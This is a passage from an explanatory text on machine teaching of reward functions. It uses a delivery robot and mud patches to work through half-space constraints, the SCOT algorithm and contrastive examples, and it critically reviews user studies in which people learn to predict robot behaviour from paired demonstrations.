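Let Φ(A) stand for the feature counts of route A, here its steps and mud patches, and let w stand for the weights. The reward of route A is then w · Φ(A), the sum of each count times its weight. If a robot that maximises its reward picks A when B is also available, A must score at least as well as B:

w · Φ(A) ≥ w · Φ(B)

Moving everything to one side gives a constraint on the weights:

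w · (Φ(A) − Φ(B)) ≥ 0

Only the differences between the routes matter. When the delivery robot takes the two-step detour, it chooses six steps and no mud over four steps and one mud patch. The detour has two more steps and one patch fewer, so:

2 × (step weight) − 1 × (mud weight) ≥ 0

Because both weights are negative, the inequality means that a mud patch loses at least as many points as two steps. On a graph with one weight on each axis, the weights that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a straight line through the origin, hence the name "half-space constraint".

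The robot's alternatives include not doing the job. In *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Admoni and Simmons (2021) used a version of the delivery robot that earned 26 points for each delivery. When the robot took ten actions to deliver a package, a viewer could infer that a delivery was worth at least ten actions, since otherwise the robot would have scored higher by quitting.

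Brown and Niekum (2018), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use these constraints to define a policy's *behaviour equivalence class*, the set of all weights under which the policy is optimal. These are the weights that pass every such test. A set of demonstrations also has a class, which contains the weights that pass the tests those demonstrations provide. This class is often larger than the policy's, because a few demonstrations may not include every informative choice. Researchers exclude weights of zero, which pass every test because they give every route the same score.

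Brown and Niekum illustrate the difference with a grid of six white and grey squares, where grey carries the larger penalty. One demonstration shows only that grey is no better than white, so the two penalties could be equal. If the robot starts in the top right corner instead, it has to take a longer route to avoid grey, and that route alone provides every constraint in the policy's class.

A large class is sometimes enough for a viewer. Brown and Niekum show that a learner can plan with any weights in the policy's class without losing reward in that environment, as long as the weights do not make every state equally good. On a grid with only single mud patches, for example, a weight of 2.5 steps per patch works as well as the true value.

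### The limits for the delivery robot

The delivery robot goes around a single mud patch when the detour takes two extra steps and through it when the detour takes four. This pair of demonstrations puts the mud penalty between two and four steps, and its true value is three.

No other detour round a single patch can narrow it further, because no detour on a square grid adds exactly three steps. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each step takes the robot to a square of the other colour, so the routes between two given squares either all have an even number of steps or all have an odd number. The lengths of any two routes therefore differ by an even number. A robot that could also move diagonally would not have this limit.

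The teacher can solve the problem by adding more patches of mud. Crossing three patches loses the robot 9 points, so it takes a detour of eight extra steps to avoid them, but not a detour of ten. Dividing eight and ten by three puts the penalty for one patch between 2.67 and 3.33 steps.

| Mud patches avoided | Longest detour the robot clearly prefers | Shortest detour it clearly refuses | Possible penalty per patch, in steps | Width of range |
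|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 to 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 8 | 10 | 2.67 to 3.33 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 10 | 14 | 2.5 to 3.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 14 | 16 | 2.8 to 3.2 | 0.4 |

A second patch reveals nothing more about the reward, because a six-step detour loses the same number of points as two patches, so the robot could take either route. The same is true of four patches and a twelve-step detour.

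In theory, a tie is the most informative scene. If the robot takes the six-step detour once and crosses the two patches once, a perfect reasoner concludes that crossing a patch is exactly as bad as taking three steps. But most people would probably conclude that the robot is inconsistent. With more than two features, a tie also fixes only one relation between the weights.

Researchers often express the remaining uncertainty as a single number. Lee and colleagues place all possible weights on the surface of a sphere and measure the area that satisfies the constraints. With two features, the sphere becomes a circle, and viewers who already know that steps and mud both lose points start with a quarter of it. The two-step detour leaves 30% of that quarter, the single-patch pair leaves 14%, and the three-patch pair leaves 4%.

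These percentages depend on the units. If a designer measured distance in blocks of two steps, the same two-step detour would leave 50% instead of 30%, although viewers would have learned the same thing. A range such as "two to four steps per patch" avoids this problem.

### Why the tighter pair is harder to read

In the single-patch pair, the second detour adds twice as many steps as the first, and viewers can see this at a glance. In the three-patch pair, the detours add eight and ten steps. If the direct route takes four steps, viewers have to tell a 12-step route from a 14-step one, count the patches, and divide by three.

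The choices also look closer with three patches than with one. In all four scenes, the better route gains the robot 1 point. With one patch, the robot loses 6 points instead of 7, or 7 instead of 8. With three patches, it loses 12 instead of 13, or 13 instead of 14. A viewer who miscounts by a couple of steps could easily think the robot made a mistake.

A pair can help even a viewer who expects mistakes. The earlier viewer started with penalties of 1, 3 and 9 points equally likely and, after seeing only the two-step detour, considered 9 the most likely. After the viewer also sees the robot refuse the four-step detour, the probabilities are about 0.32 for 1, 0.67 for 3 and 0.01 for 9, so the true penalty of 3 becomes the most likely.

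Penalties that are closer together are harder to tell apart. If the viewer is instead choosing between 2.5, 3 and 3.5, the single-patch pair gives these penalties probabilities of 0.33, 0.34 and 0.33, which is almost no help. The three-patch pair gives 0.28, 0.43 and 0.28. A viewer who assumed that the robot never makes mistakes would rule out both 2.5 and 3.5 after seeing the three-patch pair, so much of that pair's advantage depends on trusting the robot to choose correctly even when the scores are close.

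Lee, Admoni and Simmons expected this conflict between precision and ease. They suggested that people need more effort to extract the information from a demonstration with a smaller class, and that they would benefit from seeing easier examples first. When Lee and colleagues later tested demonstrations chosen to be highly informative, people did better on difficult predictions but worse on easy ones.

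How precise a pair should be depends on what the viewer has to decide. The single-patch pair is enough for the owner who wants the robot to accept up to ten extra steps per patch. The tighter pair would help someone who has to predict what the robot will do when a ten-step detour avoids three patches. Someone who thought a patch was worth 3.5 steps would wrongly expect the robot to take that detour.

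### Choosing demonstrations for an ideal learner

Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), looks for the fewest demonstrations that tell an ideal learner everything it needs to know. It works in five steps:

1. Calculate the feature counts that follow from each possible action in each state.
2. Use them to list the constraints that define the policy's behaviour equivalence class.
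3. Remove redundant constraints. For example, "at least 2 steps" is redundant if another constraint is "at least 2.67 steps".
4. Run the policy from every possible starting point and record which constraints each trajectory provides.
5. Pick the trajectory that provides the most constraints not yet covered, and repeat until none are left.

This greedy approach does not always find the smallest set. Brown and Niekum give a guarantee of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%. In coverage problems like this, that means the first few trajectories the algorithm picks cover at least 63% as many constraints as the best selection of the same size.

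Brown and Niekum compared SCOT with an earlier method by Maya Cakmak and Manuel Lopes, which picks the demonstrations that most reduce the estimated volume of the reward weights still possible. On 20 random grids with eight features, SCOT chose about 17 state-action pairs on average, and a learner that used them got 0.7% of actions wrong. The earlier method stopped after about eight pairs, and its learner got 19% of actions wrong. That was with its most thorough setting, which took almost three hours, compared with one second for SCOT. The earlier method estimated the volume from random points, which is unreliable with many features, and a single tie could reduce the volume to zero while other trade-offs were still unknown.

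If SCOT could choose among the four scenes in the single-patch and three-patch pairs, it would discard the limits of 2 and 4 steps as redundant and show only the three-patch scenes. An ideal learner would gain nothing from the easier, single-patch pair, though a person might need it to understand the harder one.

An ideal learner could infer both limits from a single trajectory. On one long delivery, the robot might take two extra steps to go around one patch and later cross another to save four steps. SCOT is therefore a useful benchmark for how much information a set of demonstrations contains, but the reason to present them as pairs has to come from the evidence that people learn by comparing.

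*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends SCOT to choose the scenes as well as the trajectories. It proves that even unlimited feedback in one environment can leave the reward uncertain if the routes there never differ in some feature that matters elsewhere. For instance, feedback in a scene without a recharge station can't show what recharging is worth.

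Their version also uses other kinds of feedback, such as comparisons, in which a teacher says which of two trajectories is better. Each comparison gives one constraint of the same form as above. A demonstration usually gives several, because it shows that the robot's route is at least as good as every alternative. With five pieces of feedback, demonstrations therefore narrowed the weights more than comparisons did. With unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them more, because a teacher can also rank two routes that the robot would never take.

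In simulations, Larian and colleagues used their algorithm to select the scenes and feedback, and the learned rewards led to zero or almost zero regret in new layouts. Random selection with the same budget did worse. In one simulation, touching lava had by far the largest penalty, but two randomly chosen trajectories rarely differed in whether they touched it, so many of the comparisons taught the learner little.

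### A procedure for building a pair

A designer who knows the robot's reward function can build a pair of scenes as follows:

1. *Fix the scene.* Choose a start, a goal and walls that leave two sensible routes, one through the mud and one around it.
2. *Choose two features.* Remove anything else that would differ between the routes, such as a recharge station.
3. *Choose what to vary.* This could be the length of the detour. The number of mud patches stays the same in both scenes and determines how precise the pair can be.
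4. *Search for the tipping point.* Plan the robot's route with a short detour that it takes and a long one that it refuses. Then try a length halfway between them, and keep halving the gap until the robot takes one length and refuses the next.
5. *Step to either side.* Use the longest detour the robot takes and the shortest it refuses, skipping any length that produces a tie.
6. *Check the result.* Confirm that moving the walls has not opened a third route, and calculate the range of penalties that the pair allows.

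Halving works because a robot that refuses one detour will also refuse any longer detour that avoids the same mud. With 32 possible lengths, the search takes about five runs of the planner. For a robot as simple as this one, the designer can also calculate the tipping point directly. Crossing three patches at 3 points each loses as many points as taking nine steps, so the pair should use detours of eight and ten steps.

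The designer can make the pair easier to read by choosing detour lengths further from the tipping point. With three patches, detours of 4 and 14 steps are much easier to tell apart than detours of 8 and 10, but they narrow the penalty only to between 1.33 and 4.67 steps. A teacher could show this pair first and the 8-and-10 pair afterwards.

### Telling viewers how the teacher chose the example

A teacher may be able to avoid this compromise by explaining how they chose the scenes. Suppose viewers see the robot take a two-step detour to avoid three patches, then refuse a ten-step detour in an otherwise identical scene. The penalty per patch must then be between 0.67 and 3.33 steps. If the teacher adds that ten steps is the shortest detour the robot refuses, viewers can infer that it would have taken eight. This narrows the range to between 2.67 and 3.33, the same range the tighter pair gives,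 even though the two detours shown look very different.

In *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples*, Mansouri, Simon and colleagues (2025) study learners with this kind of knowledge. When a learner in their model asks for the label of an example, it also receives a *contrastive example*, usually one with the opposite label. The learner knows the rule for choosing the contrastive example, so it can reject any hypothesis under which the rule would have produced a different one.

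The simplest case is a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1, with one label below it and another above. A learner that receives only labels can halve the range with each question, so it needs about ten questions to find the cut-off to within a thousandth. If it also receives the nearest example with the opposite label, one question is enough, because that example lies at the cut-off. A robot's tipping point is a cut-off of the same kind.

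A learner gains less from knowing a looser rule for choosing the contrastive example. If it can be any opposite example within a distance the learner specifies, finding the cut-off takes about as many questions as without contrasts. By analogy, telling viewers that "the robot refuses some detours of up to ten steps" would be much less useful than telling them the shortest detour it refuses.

Brown and Niekum tried a related idea with a learner that assumes its teacher picks informative demonstrations. For each candidate reward function, the learner computes what a good teacher would have shown, and it lowers the candidate's probability if the actual demonstrations were either more or less informative than those. In a simulated ball-sorting task with 50 random reward functions, it learned from SCOT's demonstrations more efficiently than a standard learner did. The assumption could mislead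 a viewer who watches a robot during ordinary work, when nobody has chosen the scene to be informative.

Contrastive examples can also be almost useless. Mansouri and colleagues describe a task in which the label depends on whether an odd number of certain switches are on. Flipping any one of those switches changes the label, so every contrastive example may differ in the same switch and reveal nothing about the others.

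### When the most informative pair changes two features

The procedure above varies one thing at a time, but this does not always give a perfect reasoner the most information. Suppose another robot loses 3.2 points per mud patch and 1 per step, and the teacher can use up to three patches.

| Pair | Robot takes | Robot refuses | Possible penalty per patch, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two patches in both scenes | 6 extra steps | 8 extra steps | 3 to 4 |
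| Three patches in both scenes | 8 extra steps | 10 extra steps | 2.67 to 3.33 |
| Two patches, then three | 6 extra steps | 10 extra steps | 3 to 3.33 |

The last pair changes both the length of the detour and the amount of mud, but its range is half as wide as the best controlled pair's.

The theory of contrastive examples suggests a more general reason to expect this. According to *Learning Half-Spaces from Perturbed Contrastive Examples* (Alavi Razavi Ravari, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026), a learner that receives the nearest opposite example needs only one question to identify an entire half-space. The shortest path from a point to a straight boundary meets it at a right angle, so a learner that knows it has received the nearest opposite example can draw the boundary through that example, perpendicular to the line between the two examples.

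Neither paper studies reward functions, so applying the result to robot demonstrations is an extrapolation. The mathematics still carries over, because each choice between mud and a detour is a point with two coordinates, the number of extra steps and the number of patches avoided. The delivery robot takes a detour when three times the number of patches exceeds the number of extra steps, so a straight line separates the detours it takes from those it doesn't take.

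Suppose that in the first scene the robot takes a two-step detour that avoids four patches. If one step counts as the same distance as one patch, the nearest point on the line is a three-step detour that avoids one patch. This detour is one step longer and avoids three fewer patches, so a learner who knows the rule can infer that one patch is worth three steps. Reaching the line by changing only the detour's length would take a much larger change, from two steps to twelve.

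The nearest opposite example generally changes every feature with a nonzero weight, in proportion to that weight. For an ideal learner who knows the rule, the most useful contrast therefore usually changes several features at once.

In real scenes, the grid has no three-step detour, so the nearest scene in which the robot clearly refuses has a four-step detour that avoids one patch. The change is now two more steps and three fewer patches, which would suggest that a patch is worth only 1.5 steps. A more careful learner would check which nearer scenes the rule excludes and conclude that a patch is worth between two and four steps, the same range that the single-patch pair gives.

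Alavi Razavi Ravari and colleagues study this kind of inaccuracy by letting the contrastive example miss the nearest point by an amount that depends on how far the first example is from the boundary. If the error shrinks fast enough near the boundary, one question is still enough when the boundary passes through the zero point, as the robot's does. Other boundaries take more questions, but often far fewer than without contrasts. The error does not shrink this way on a grid, so asking about a scene close to the tipping point would not bring the same benefit.

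The result also depends on how the designer measures the difference between two scenes. If one patch counted as much as ten steps, a different scene would be nearest. Mansouri and colleagues show how much this can matter with a task in which a single question is enough to learn a rule about any number of switches. Adding one more switch that reverses every label makes the contrastive examples useless, because the nearest opposite example then always differs in the new switch.

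An ideal learner can use a pair that changes two features because it tests every possible set of weights against both choices. To get the same precision, a person would have to infer from the first choice that a patch is worth at least three steps and from the second that it is worth at most 3.33, without being able to tell which of the two changes made the robot switch routes.

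## Experiments that show two behaviours in the same scene

Calculations for a perfect reasoner set an upper limit on what a pair of demonstrations can teach, and only experiments can measure how close people come to it. Several researchers have shown people two behaviours in the same scene, either by running two robots side by side or by asking people to correct a wrong route. Their work builds on a simpler method in which people watch one robot many times.

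### Watching one robot many times

Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, tested how well people learn to predict a robot's movements from examples alone, which they called *familiarization*. In each of six test scenes, 25 people saw the starting position of a robot arm and imagined how it would reach across a table for a bottle. They then watched three videos and chose the one that matched their expectation. They took the test again after seeing the robot reach for the bottle in 13 different places, and their accuracy rose from 62% to 77%.

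People did best, at 84%, on scenes they had watched during training. When the bottle stood in a new place, training made no difference. Dragan and Srinivasa acknowledge that some of the overall gain may have come from taking the same test twice.

This robot moved much as people expected even before their training, so the researchers repeated the experiment with a less natural motion and 24 other people. The first robot penalised movement equally in every joint. The second penalised movement in the wrist more than in the shoulder, so it moved its shoulder more and its wrist less. Accuracy rose only from 34% to 48%. When the natural motion was one of the options, people still chose it 48% of the time after training and the correct motion 43% of the time. Groups that watched 21 or 29 examples instead of 13 did no better.

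These two motions differ in how much the robot moves its shoulder to avoid moving its wrist. Each person trained on only one motion. The first group never saw the less natural motion, and the second group saw the natural one only as an unlabelled option in the test. Showing both motions in one scene, with labels, would have made a two-robot pair.

People also became bolder after familiarization. In a third experiment, 16 people stood as close to the real robot as they could while feeling sure that the arm would not hit them. After watching videos of its motion, they stood about 19 cm closer on average, and half stood closer than was safe. The experiment had no untrained group for comparison, so some people may have moved closer only because they were repeating the exercise.

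### Adding a second robot as a contrast

Booth and colleagues had suggested that seeing different policies first might help such viewers. Three members of that team then tested the idea with a robot arm in *Varying How We Teach* (Horter, Glassman and colleagues, 2023). They used three motion planners, programs that decide how the arm gets from one position to another.

| Planner | How the arm moves | Role in the experiment |
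|---|---|---|
| Natural | Smoothly, much as people expect | Wrong answer in the test |
| Wrist-first | One joint at a time, starting at the wrist | The motion to learn |
| Shoulder-first | One joint at a time, starting at the shoulder | Wrong answer in the test, and the contrast in training |

One group received no teaching. The familiarization group watched 14 videos of the wrist-first arm, each with a different end position. The contrast group also watched 14 videos, but in seven side-by-side pairs. Each pair showed the wrist-first and shoulder-first arms moving between the same two positions, with a label marking the wrist-first arm as correct.

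Everyone then took the same six-scene test, choosing among videos of all three planners for each scene. For the groups that had been taught, two scenes repeated positions from the training, two had a new starting position and two had a new end position.

| | No teaching | Familiarization | Contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 18 | 19 | 21 |
| Correct in all six scenes | 2.0% | 52.4% | 70.2% |
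| Correct in the two familiar scenes | – | 57.1% | 65.8% |
| Correct in the four new scenes | – | 50.0% | 72.4% |

The untaught group scored far below the 33% expected from guessing because 89.9% of its answers were the natural motion. People could therefore improve a great deal just by learning that this robot moves oddly. Someone who learned only that and guessed between the two odd motions would score 50%, close to the familiarization group's score. That group may have learned little about the order of the joints, while the contrast group apparently learned something. A breakdown of the wrong answers would test this explanation, but Horter and colleagues give only the totals.

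### How far the result supports contrast

The contrast group got about one more question right out of six than the familiarization group. Horter and colleagues report p = 0.08 and acknowledge that the difference is not statistically significant. Their p-value matches a one-sided test, which tests only whether contrast did better. The more usual two-sided test gives about 0.16. The difference is about 0.45 standard deviations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.2 to 1.1, so the true benefit could be large or zero.

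The reported p-value for the new scenes is 0.01, which would be about 0.02 in a two-sided test. The test has 78 degrees of freedom, which implies 80 independent scores, but the two groups had only 40 people in total. Each person apparently contributed two scores, probably one for new starting positions and one for new end positions. Someone who had worked out how the robot moves would tend to do well on both, so the scores were probably not independent. If the correlation between them was 0.5, the two-sided p-value would be about 0.06. It would be below 0.05 only if the correlation was less than about 0.35.

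The advantage of contrast was 22 percentage points in new scenes and 9 in familiar ones. Horter and colleagues conclude that contrast is especially helpful in new settings, but they did not test whether the two advantages differed, and each person saw only two familiar scenes. The paper also appears to swap the group sizes, though this would make little difference to the conclusions. A score of 70.2% fits 80 correct answers out of 114, or six answers from each of 19 people, but 21 people giving six answers each could not produce that percentage.

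A more serious problem is that the test reused a wrong answer from the lesson. The contrast group had already seen the shoulder-first motion seven times beside the correct one, while the familiarization group first saw it in the test. Some people in the contrast group may simply have remembered which motion to reject. A test with an unfamiliar wrong answer, such as an arm that starts with its elbow, would show whether they could recognise the right order.

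The groups also saw their videos in different layouts, so the contrast group may have done better because it saw incorrect motions, because it saw two videos together, or both. But it saw the correct motion in only half as many positions, which makes its higher score in new scenes more impressive.

Even a clear benefit here might not extend to reward trade-offs. The planners differ in the order in which they move the joints, which a careful viewer can see in a single video, whereas viewers have to infer a trade-off from what the robot gives up. Familiarization raised accuracy by about 50 points for joint order, but by only 14 for Dragan and Srinivasa's robot that spared its wrist. This fits the idea that trade-offs are harder to learn, although the studies used different robots, tests and starting points.

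Horter, Booth and Gadiraju (2024), in *Helping People Predict Agent Behaviors by Operationalizing the Variation Theory of Learning*, extended the work to a robot arm that picks up and places objects, and to simulated highway driving. They found evidence that lessons based on variation theory can help people identify an agent's behaviour in new settings. They describe identification as an intermediate step towards testing whether people can predict new behaviour. Someone can identify a motion by ruling out the other options, as in the 2023 test, but to predict a route they have to produce it themselves.

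### Finding scenes where two robots disagree

Two robots with different policies may still behave alike in most scenes, so a designer has to find scenes where they differ. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, developed a program that does this for simulated agents:

1. The program runs one agent, the leader, and checks at each step which action the other agent would take.
2. When their actions differ, it lets the second agent continue separately for a few steps and records both routes.
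3. It returns the second agent to the point where they split and goes on following the leader.
4. It repeats the process with the roles reversed, because the leader determines which situations come up.
5. It ranks the disagreements by how much the agents' prospects differ at the end of the two routes, and makes a video of the top five with both agents on screen.

In the first experiment, 74 people tried to pick the better of two agents playing Frogger, a video game in which a frog has to cross a road and a river. Some people watched the disagreements, while others watched a separate video of each agent's most important moments. Those who saw the disagreements chose correctly more often for all three pairs of agents. Some people in the other group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog jumping between logs without an obvious plan.

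The two groups saw different moments as well as different layouts, so either could explain the result. Du, Murthy and Driggs-Campbell (2023), in *Conveying Autonomous Robot Capabilities through Contrasting Behaviour Summaries*, separated these factors by always showing two simulated robots in the same scene and varying only the method of choosing scenes. The robots had to cross a crowd of ten simulated people. In some clips, the crowd moved at random. In the others, the crowd followed movements that a program had found by searching for ones that would make the robots act differently and end up far apart.

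Forty people judged which robot in each pair was better. They were right 95.0% of the time with the scenes from the search, but only 54.2% of the time with the random scenes, barely better than guessing. They put three robots in the correct order 65% of the time with the search and 30% without it. Each method supplied only six clips, so the exact percentages may not hold for other scenes. But the poor result with random scenes suggests that showing two robots together helps little if the scene doesn't show how they differ.

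People can judge which robot is better without knowing either one's reward function. Du and colleagues' robots were the same learning program at three stages of training, so they had learned from the same reward function and differed mainly in skill.

Amitai and Amir's second experiment came closer to testing whether people can learn trade-offs. They trained three simulated cars with different reward functions, all of which included a reward for avoiding collisions:

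- *ClearLane* also gained reward for speed and for distance from the vehicle ahead.
- *SocialDistance* also gained reward for distance from several of the nearest vehicles.
- *FastRight* also gained reward for speed and for staying in the right-hand lane.

Forty-five people saw both kinds of summary and judged which car in a pair showed a given trait more strongly. The results were mixed. For FastRight and SocialDistance, people did better with the disagreement summaries (p = 0.014). Amitai and Amir attribute most of this difference to an unlucky set of clips in the other condition, which showed SocialDistance only in the right-hand lane.

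On one question about ClearLane and FastRight, people did worse with the disagreements, though this could have been chance (p = 0.187). In some of those clips, ClearLane had no vehicles in its lane, so it could drive faster than FastRight, which made it seem less concerned with keeping its distance. ClearLane did not have to give up any speed for distance in these clips, so viewers could not see how it traded one for the other.

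Amitai and Amir left out the third pair, ClearLane and SocialDistance, because both cars were rewarded for keeping their distance. Yet this pair was arguably the closest to a minimal pair, since the cars differed mainly in whether they were also rewarded for speed.

The program's ranking of disagreements is also poorly suited to teaching trade-offs, because it counts only the reward each agent can still expect at the end of its recorded route and ignores any penalty along the way. Suppose one delivery robot crosses the mud while another is still walking round it. The first is closer to the goal and so can expect more reward, but the ranking leaves out the points it has just lost in the mud.

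### Asking people to correct a wrong route

A designer can also pair a robot's route with one that it would reject. Narayan tried a version of this in the 2025 thesis, borrowing from lessons in which students explain and correct a wrong solution, called an *erroneous example*. The 39 participants learned about two simulated robots from demonstrations that Lee and colleagues had used, and took practice tests in one of three formats between the demonstrations.

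| Format | Task in each practice test | Took part | Returned the next day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Give the robot's route in a new scene | 14 | 12 |
| Self-explanation | Give the route and explain it in writing | 13 | 8 |
| Erroneous example | Explain why a given route is wrong, then give and explain the right one | 12 | 10 |

Narayan based the wrong routes on common mistakes by people in Lee's earlier study. If no single route accounted for most of the mistakes on a test, Narayan looked for routes that reflected the same false belief. In one test, people made two mistakes that both took the robot through the mud. Either route would make sense to someone who thought a mud patch lost the robot fewer points than two steps.

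After the lessons, everyone predicted the robots' routes in new scenes, and 30 people took a second test 24 to 36 hours later. The format made no significant difference to the number of correct routes or to regret on either day. It also made no significant difference to people's ratings of how much the practice tests had improved their understanding or how taxing they had found the learning. The p-values for these comparisons ranged from 0.25 to 0.93.

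Narayan found some trends in how much people remembered, but none was statistically significant. Both groups that had written explanations gave more correct routes on the second test than on the first, while the prediction group gave fewer. Regret fell most in the self-explanation group. But five of the 13 people in that group did not return, compared with two in each of the other groups, so the trend may partly reflect who came back.

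The groups were also too small to reveal a modest benefit. With 13 people in each of two groups, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.15 standard deviations. Narayan estimates that a better study would need 20 to 40 people per group. If the effect were 0.37 standard deviations, the average that Alfieri and colleagues found for comparing the same cases, a study would need about 115 people per group.

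A larger study with the same design could still underestimate the value of contrasts, because all three groups saw some. Whenever people gave a wrong route in a practice test, the feedback showed it beside the robot's best route, so even the prediction group saw contrasts based on its own mistakes. The erroneous-example group also had to explain its answers, so isolating the effect of the wrong routes requires comparing it with the self-explanation group. The trend in regret does not suggest that the wrong routes added any benefit.

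### Errors about decimals and errors about robots

The classroom studies that Narayan drew on had more encouraging results. In one, from 2012, Bruce McLaren and colleagues taught decimals to middle-school students, many of whom think a decimal with more digits is larger, so that 0.34 is more than 0.9. After the lesson, some students solved word problems, while others explained and corrected a wrong answer based on a common misconception. According to Narayan, the second group did better on a delayed test, and other studies found that erroneous examples helped students of different ages remember what they had learned. Narayan also cites studies in which school pupils and medical students learned more when they explained their reasoning.

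Narayan's trends loosely match this pattern, because the groups that wrote explanations improved by the second day. However, correcting a misconception about decimals may teach more than correcting a robot's route, because a student who learns to compare decimals by place value can apply that rule to every pair. Learning that the delivery robot takes a two-step detour round mud gives a viewer only a lower limit on the mud penalty.

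Learners' existing knowledge may also matter. Narayan reports that erroneous examples in mathematics tend to help students who already know more about the topic. The participants in the robot study saw coloured shapes in place of mud and recharge stations, so they could use little of what they already knew, and many may not have had a firm misconception to correct. Narayan suggests that erroneous examples may suit people already familiar with autonomous agents, while beginners may need to see only correct demonstrations.

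Participants may also have put too little thought into their explanations, some of which were very short or made no sense. In pilot sessions, people often rated a test as more informative when it confirmed what they already believed. Their ratings may therefore be a poor measure of whether an erroneous example has corrected a mistake.

A designer could make erroneous examples more informative by using two with opposite mistakes. In one, the delivery robot would cross the mud even though the dry detour takes only two extra steps. In the other, it would take a detour of four extra steps to avoid the mud. Someone who corrected both routes and understood why each was wrong would learn a lower and an upper limit on the mud penalty, as they would from a two-scene pair.

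## Experiments that show one robot in nearly identical scenes

A two-scene pair shows the same robot going round the mud in one scene and through it in the other, so it doesn't need to include a wrong route. Michael Lee, Henny Admoni and Reid Simmons of Carnegie Mellon University came close to testing such pairs in 2021, when they taught people with sequences of scenes that looked as alike as possible. They ran a follow-up study in 2022.

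### Three worlds and three levels of difficulty

The 2021 paper, *Machine Teaching for Human Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, covers two online experiments, with 54 and 108 participants. Everyone learned about a robot in three grid worlds:

- *Delivery:* The robot gains points for delivering a package and loses points in mud.
- *Two-goal:* The robot can go to either of two goals, and one is worth more than the other.
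- *Skateboard:* The robot gains points for reaching a goal, and loses fewer points per step once it has picked up a skateboard.

The robot received a penalty for every step, and it quit immediately if it would lose more than it gained by doing the job. Participants knew which features mattered but not their weights. Abstract shapes represented the objects.

After watching the demonstrations for a world, participants entered the robot's best route in six new scenes, two at each of three levels of difficulty. A route counted as correct only if it earned the highest possible reward. Lee, Admoni and Simmons classed a scene as hard if only a narrow range of weights would produce the right route, as happens when a small change in the robot's weights would change its best route. Accuracy fell as the classified difficulty rose, from 89% on easy scenes to 68% on medium ones and 36% on hard ones.

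### More information did not mean better predictions

The first experiment varied how much the demonstrations would teach an ideal learner. One group saw demonstrations from SCOT, the algorithm that looks for the fewest demonstrations such a learner needs. Two other groups saw the same number of demonstrations, two or three per world, but these narrowed down the weights less.

The SCOT group got 61% of the tests right, compared with 65% for the group with moderately informative demonstrations and 67% for the group with the least informative ones. These differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.30). With 18 people per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more. Still, the SCOT group showed no sign of the advantage an ideal learner would have had, and people rated the SCOT demonstrations as the least informative.

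The scenes' appearance may partly explain the result. The researchers picked simple, varied scenes for the two less informative sets, whereas SCOT takes no account of how a scene looks. The result is still a reason for caution about pairs like the one with three mud patches, which is precise but hard to read.

### How the algorithm picks similar scenes

The second experiment varied the look of the scenes. In its standard form, the algorithm built a sequence of five demonstrations as follows:

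1. Choose the SCOT demonstrations, which will come last in the lesson.
2. Rank all the possible demonstrations by how much they narrow down the weights. There were 25,600 in the delivery world. Divide the ranking into six groups, and draw candidates from every other group.
3. Starting with the most informative candidates, keep those that look most like the previous choice. To measure this, the algorithm lists what each scene contains and where, such as a mud patch on a particular square, and counts the differences.
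4. Among the remaining candidates, choose the simplest scene. In the delivery world, this is the one with the fewest mud patches.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 for each group, then reverse the sequence so that viewers see the easiest demonstrations first.

The aim was to show viewers a change in the scene, such as a new mud patch, that altered the robot's route while everything else stayed the same. Demonstrations from different groups often show different behaviour, and the similarity rule keeps the rest of the scene as constant as possible.

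But the algorithm never checks that the behaviour has changed. It also compares scenes by appearance, so a mud patch in a far corner counts as much as one on the robot's path. Two scenes can therefore look similar without forming a minimal pair, which must differ in a single relevant respect. Lee's thesis illustrates the method with a sequence in which one extra mud patch changes the robot's route, but Lee picked that sequence by hand to show the ideal. The sequences that participants saw may have been further from that ideal.

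### Better scores on hard tests

Half of the 108 participants saw scenes that followed the rules for similarity and simplicity. For the other half, Lee, Admoni and Simmons reversed both rules, so the algorithm chose the least similar and most cluttered candidates.

On hard tests, people who had seen the similar, simple scenes got 45% right, compared with 31% for the others (p < 0.001). Each person took six hard tests, so the gain was a little less than one extra correct route per person. The groups did not differ significantly on easy or medium tests, or across all tests combined (p = 0.13). The overall result corresponds to a benefit of about 0.3 standard deviations (95% interval roughly −0.1 to 0.7).

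Similarity and simplicity changed together, so the experiment cannot show that similarity caused the gain on hard tests. Removing stray mud patches makes a scene easier to understand even for someone who never compares it with another scene. To separate the two explanations, a researcher would need one group that saw simple but dissimilar scenes and another that saw cluttered scenes that looked alike.

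The size of the gain is also hard to interpret, because the comparison group saw scenes that the algorithm had made as dissimilar and cluttered as it could. Randomly chosen scenes would probably fall in between, so the benefit over ordinary demonstrations is likely to be smaller than 14 percentage points.

Lee later analysed each world separately and found a significant gain on hard tests only in the skateboard world, where people scored 62% with similar, simple scenes and 33% with the others. The average gap across all three worlds was 14 points, so the gap in the other two must have averaged about 6 points.

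Lee suggests that the skateboard world is harder because people have to consider the whole route. To know whether the skateboard is worth fetching, they need the distance to it and from there to the goal. With mud, they can mostly compare crossing a patch with going around it. Similar scenes may therefore help most when the relevant difference is hard to spot.

But the skateboard world is also where a strict minimal pair is hardest to build, because riding changes the penalty for a step. The gain was not significant in the delivery world, where a designer can easily isolate a single patch of mud. The result is therefore weaker evidence for minimal pairs than it appears from the headline figures.

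### When viewers mistake two scenes for one

People rated the similar, simple scenes as taking more mental effort (p = 0.03) and being more puzzling (p = 0.02) than the dissimilar, cluttered ones. Lee, Admoni and Simmons had expected the opposite. They think vague questions were partly responsible, citing one participant who gave a high effort rating because it was hard to remember that the robot could quit.

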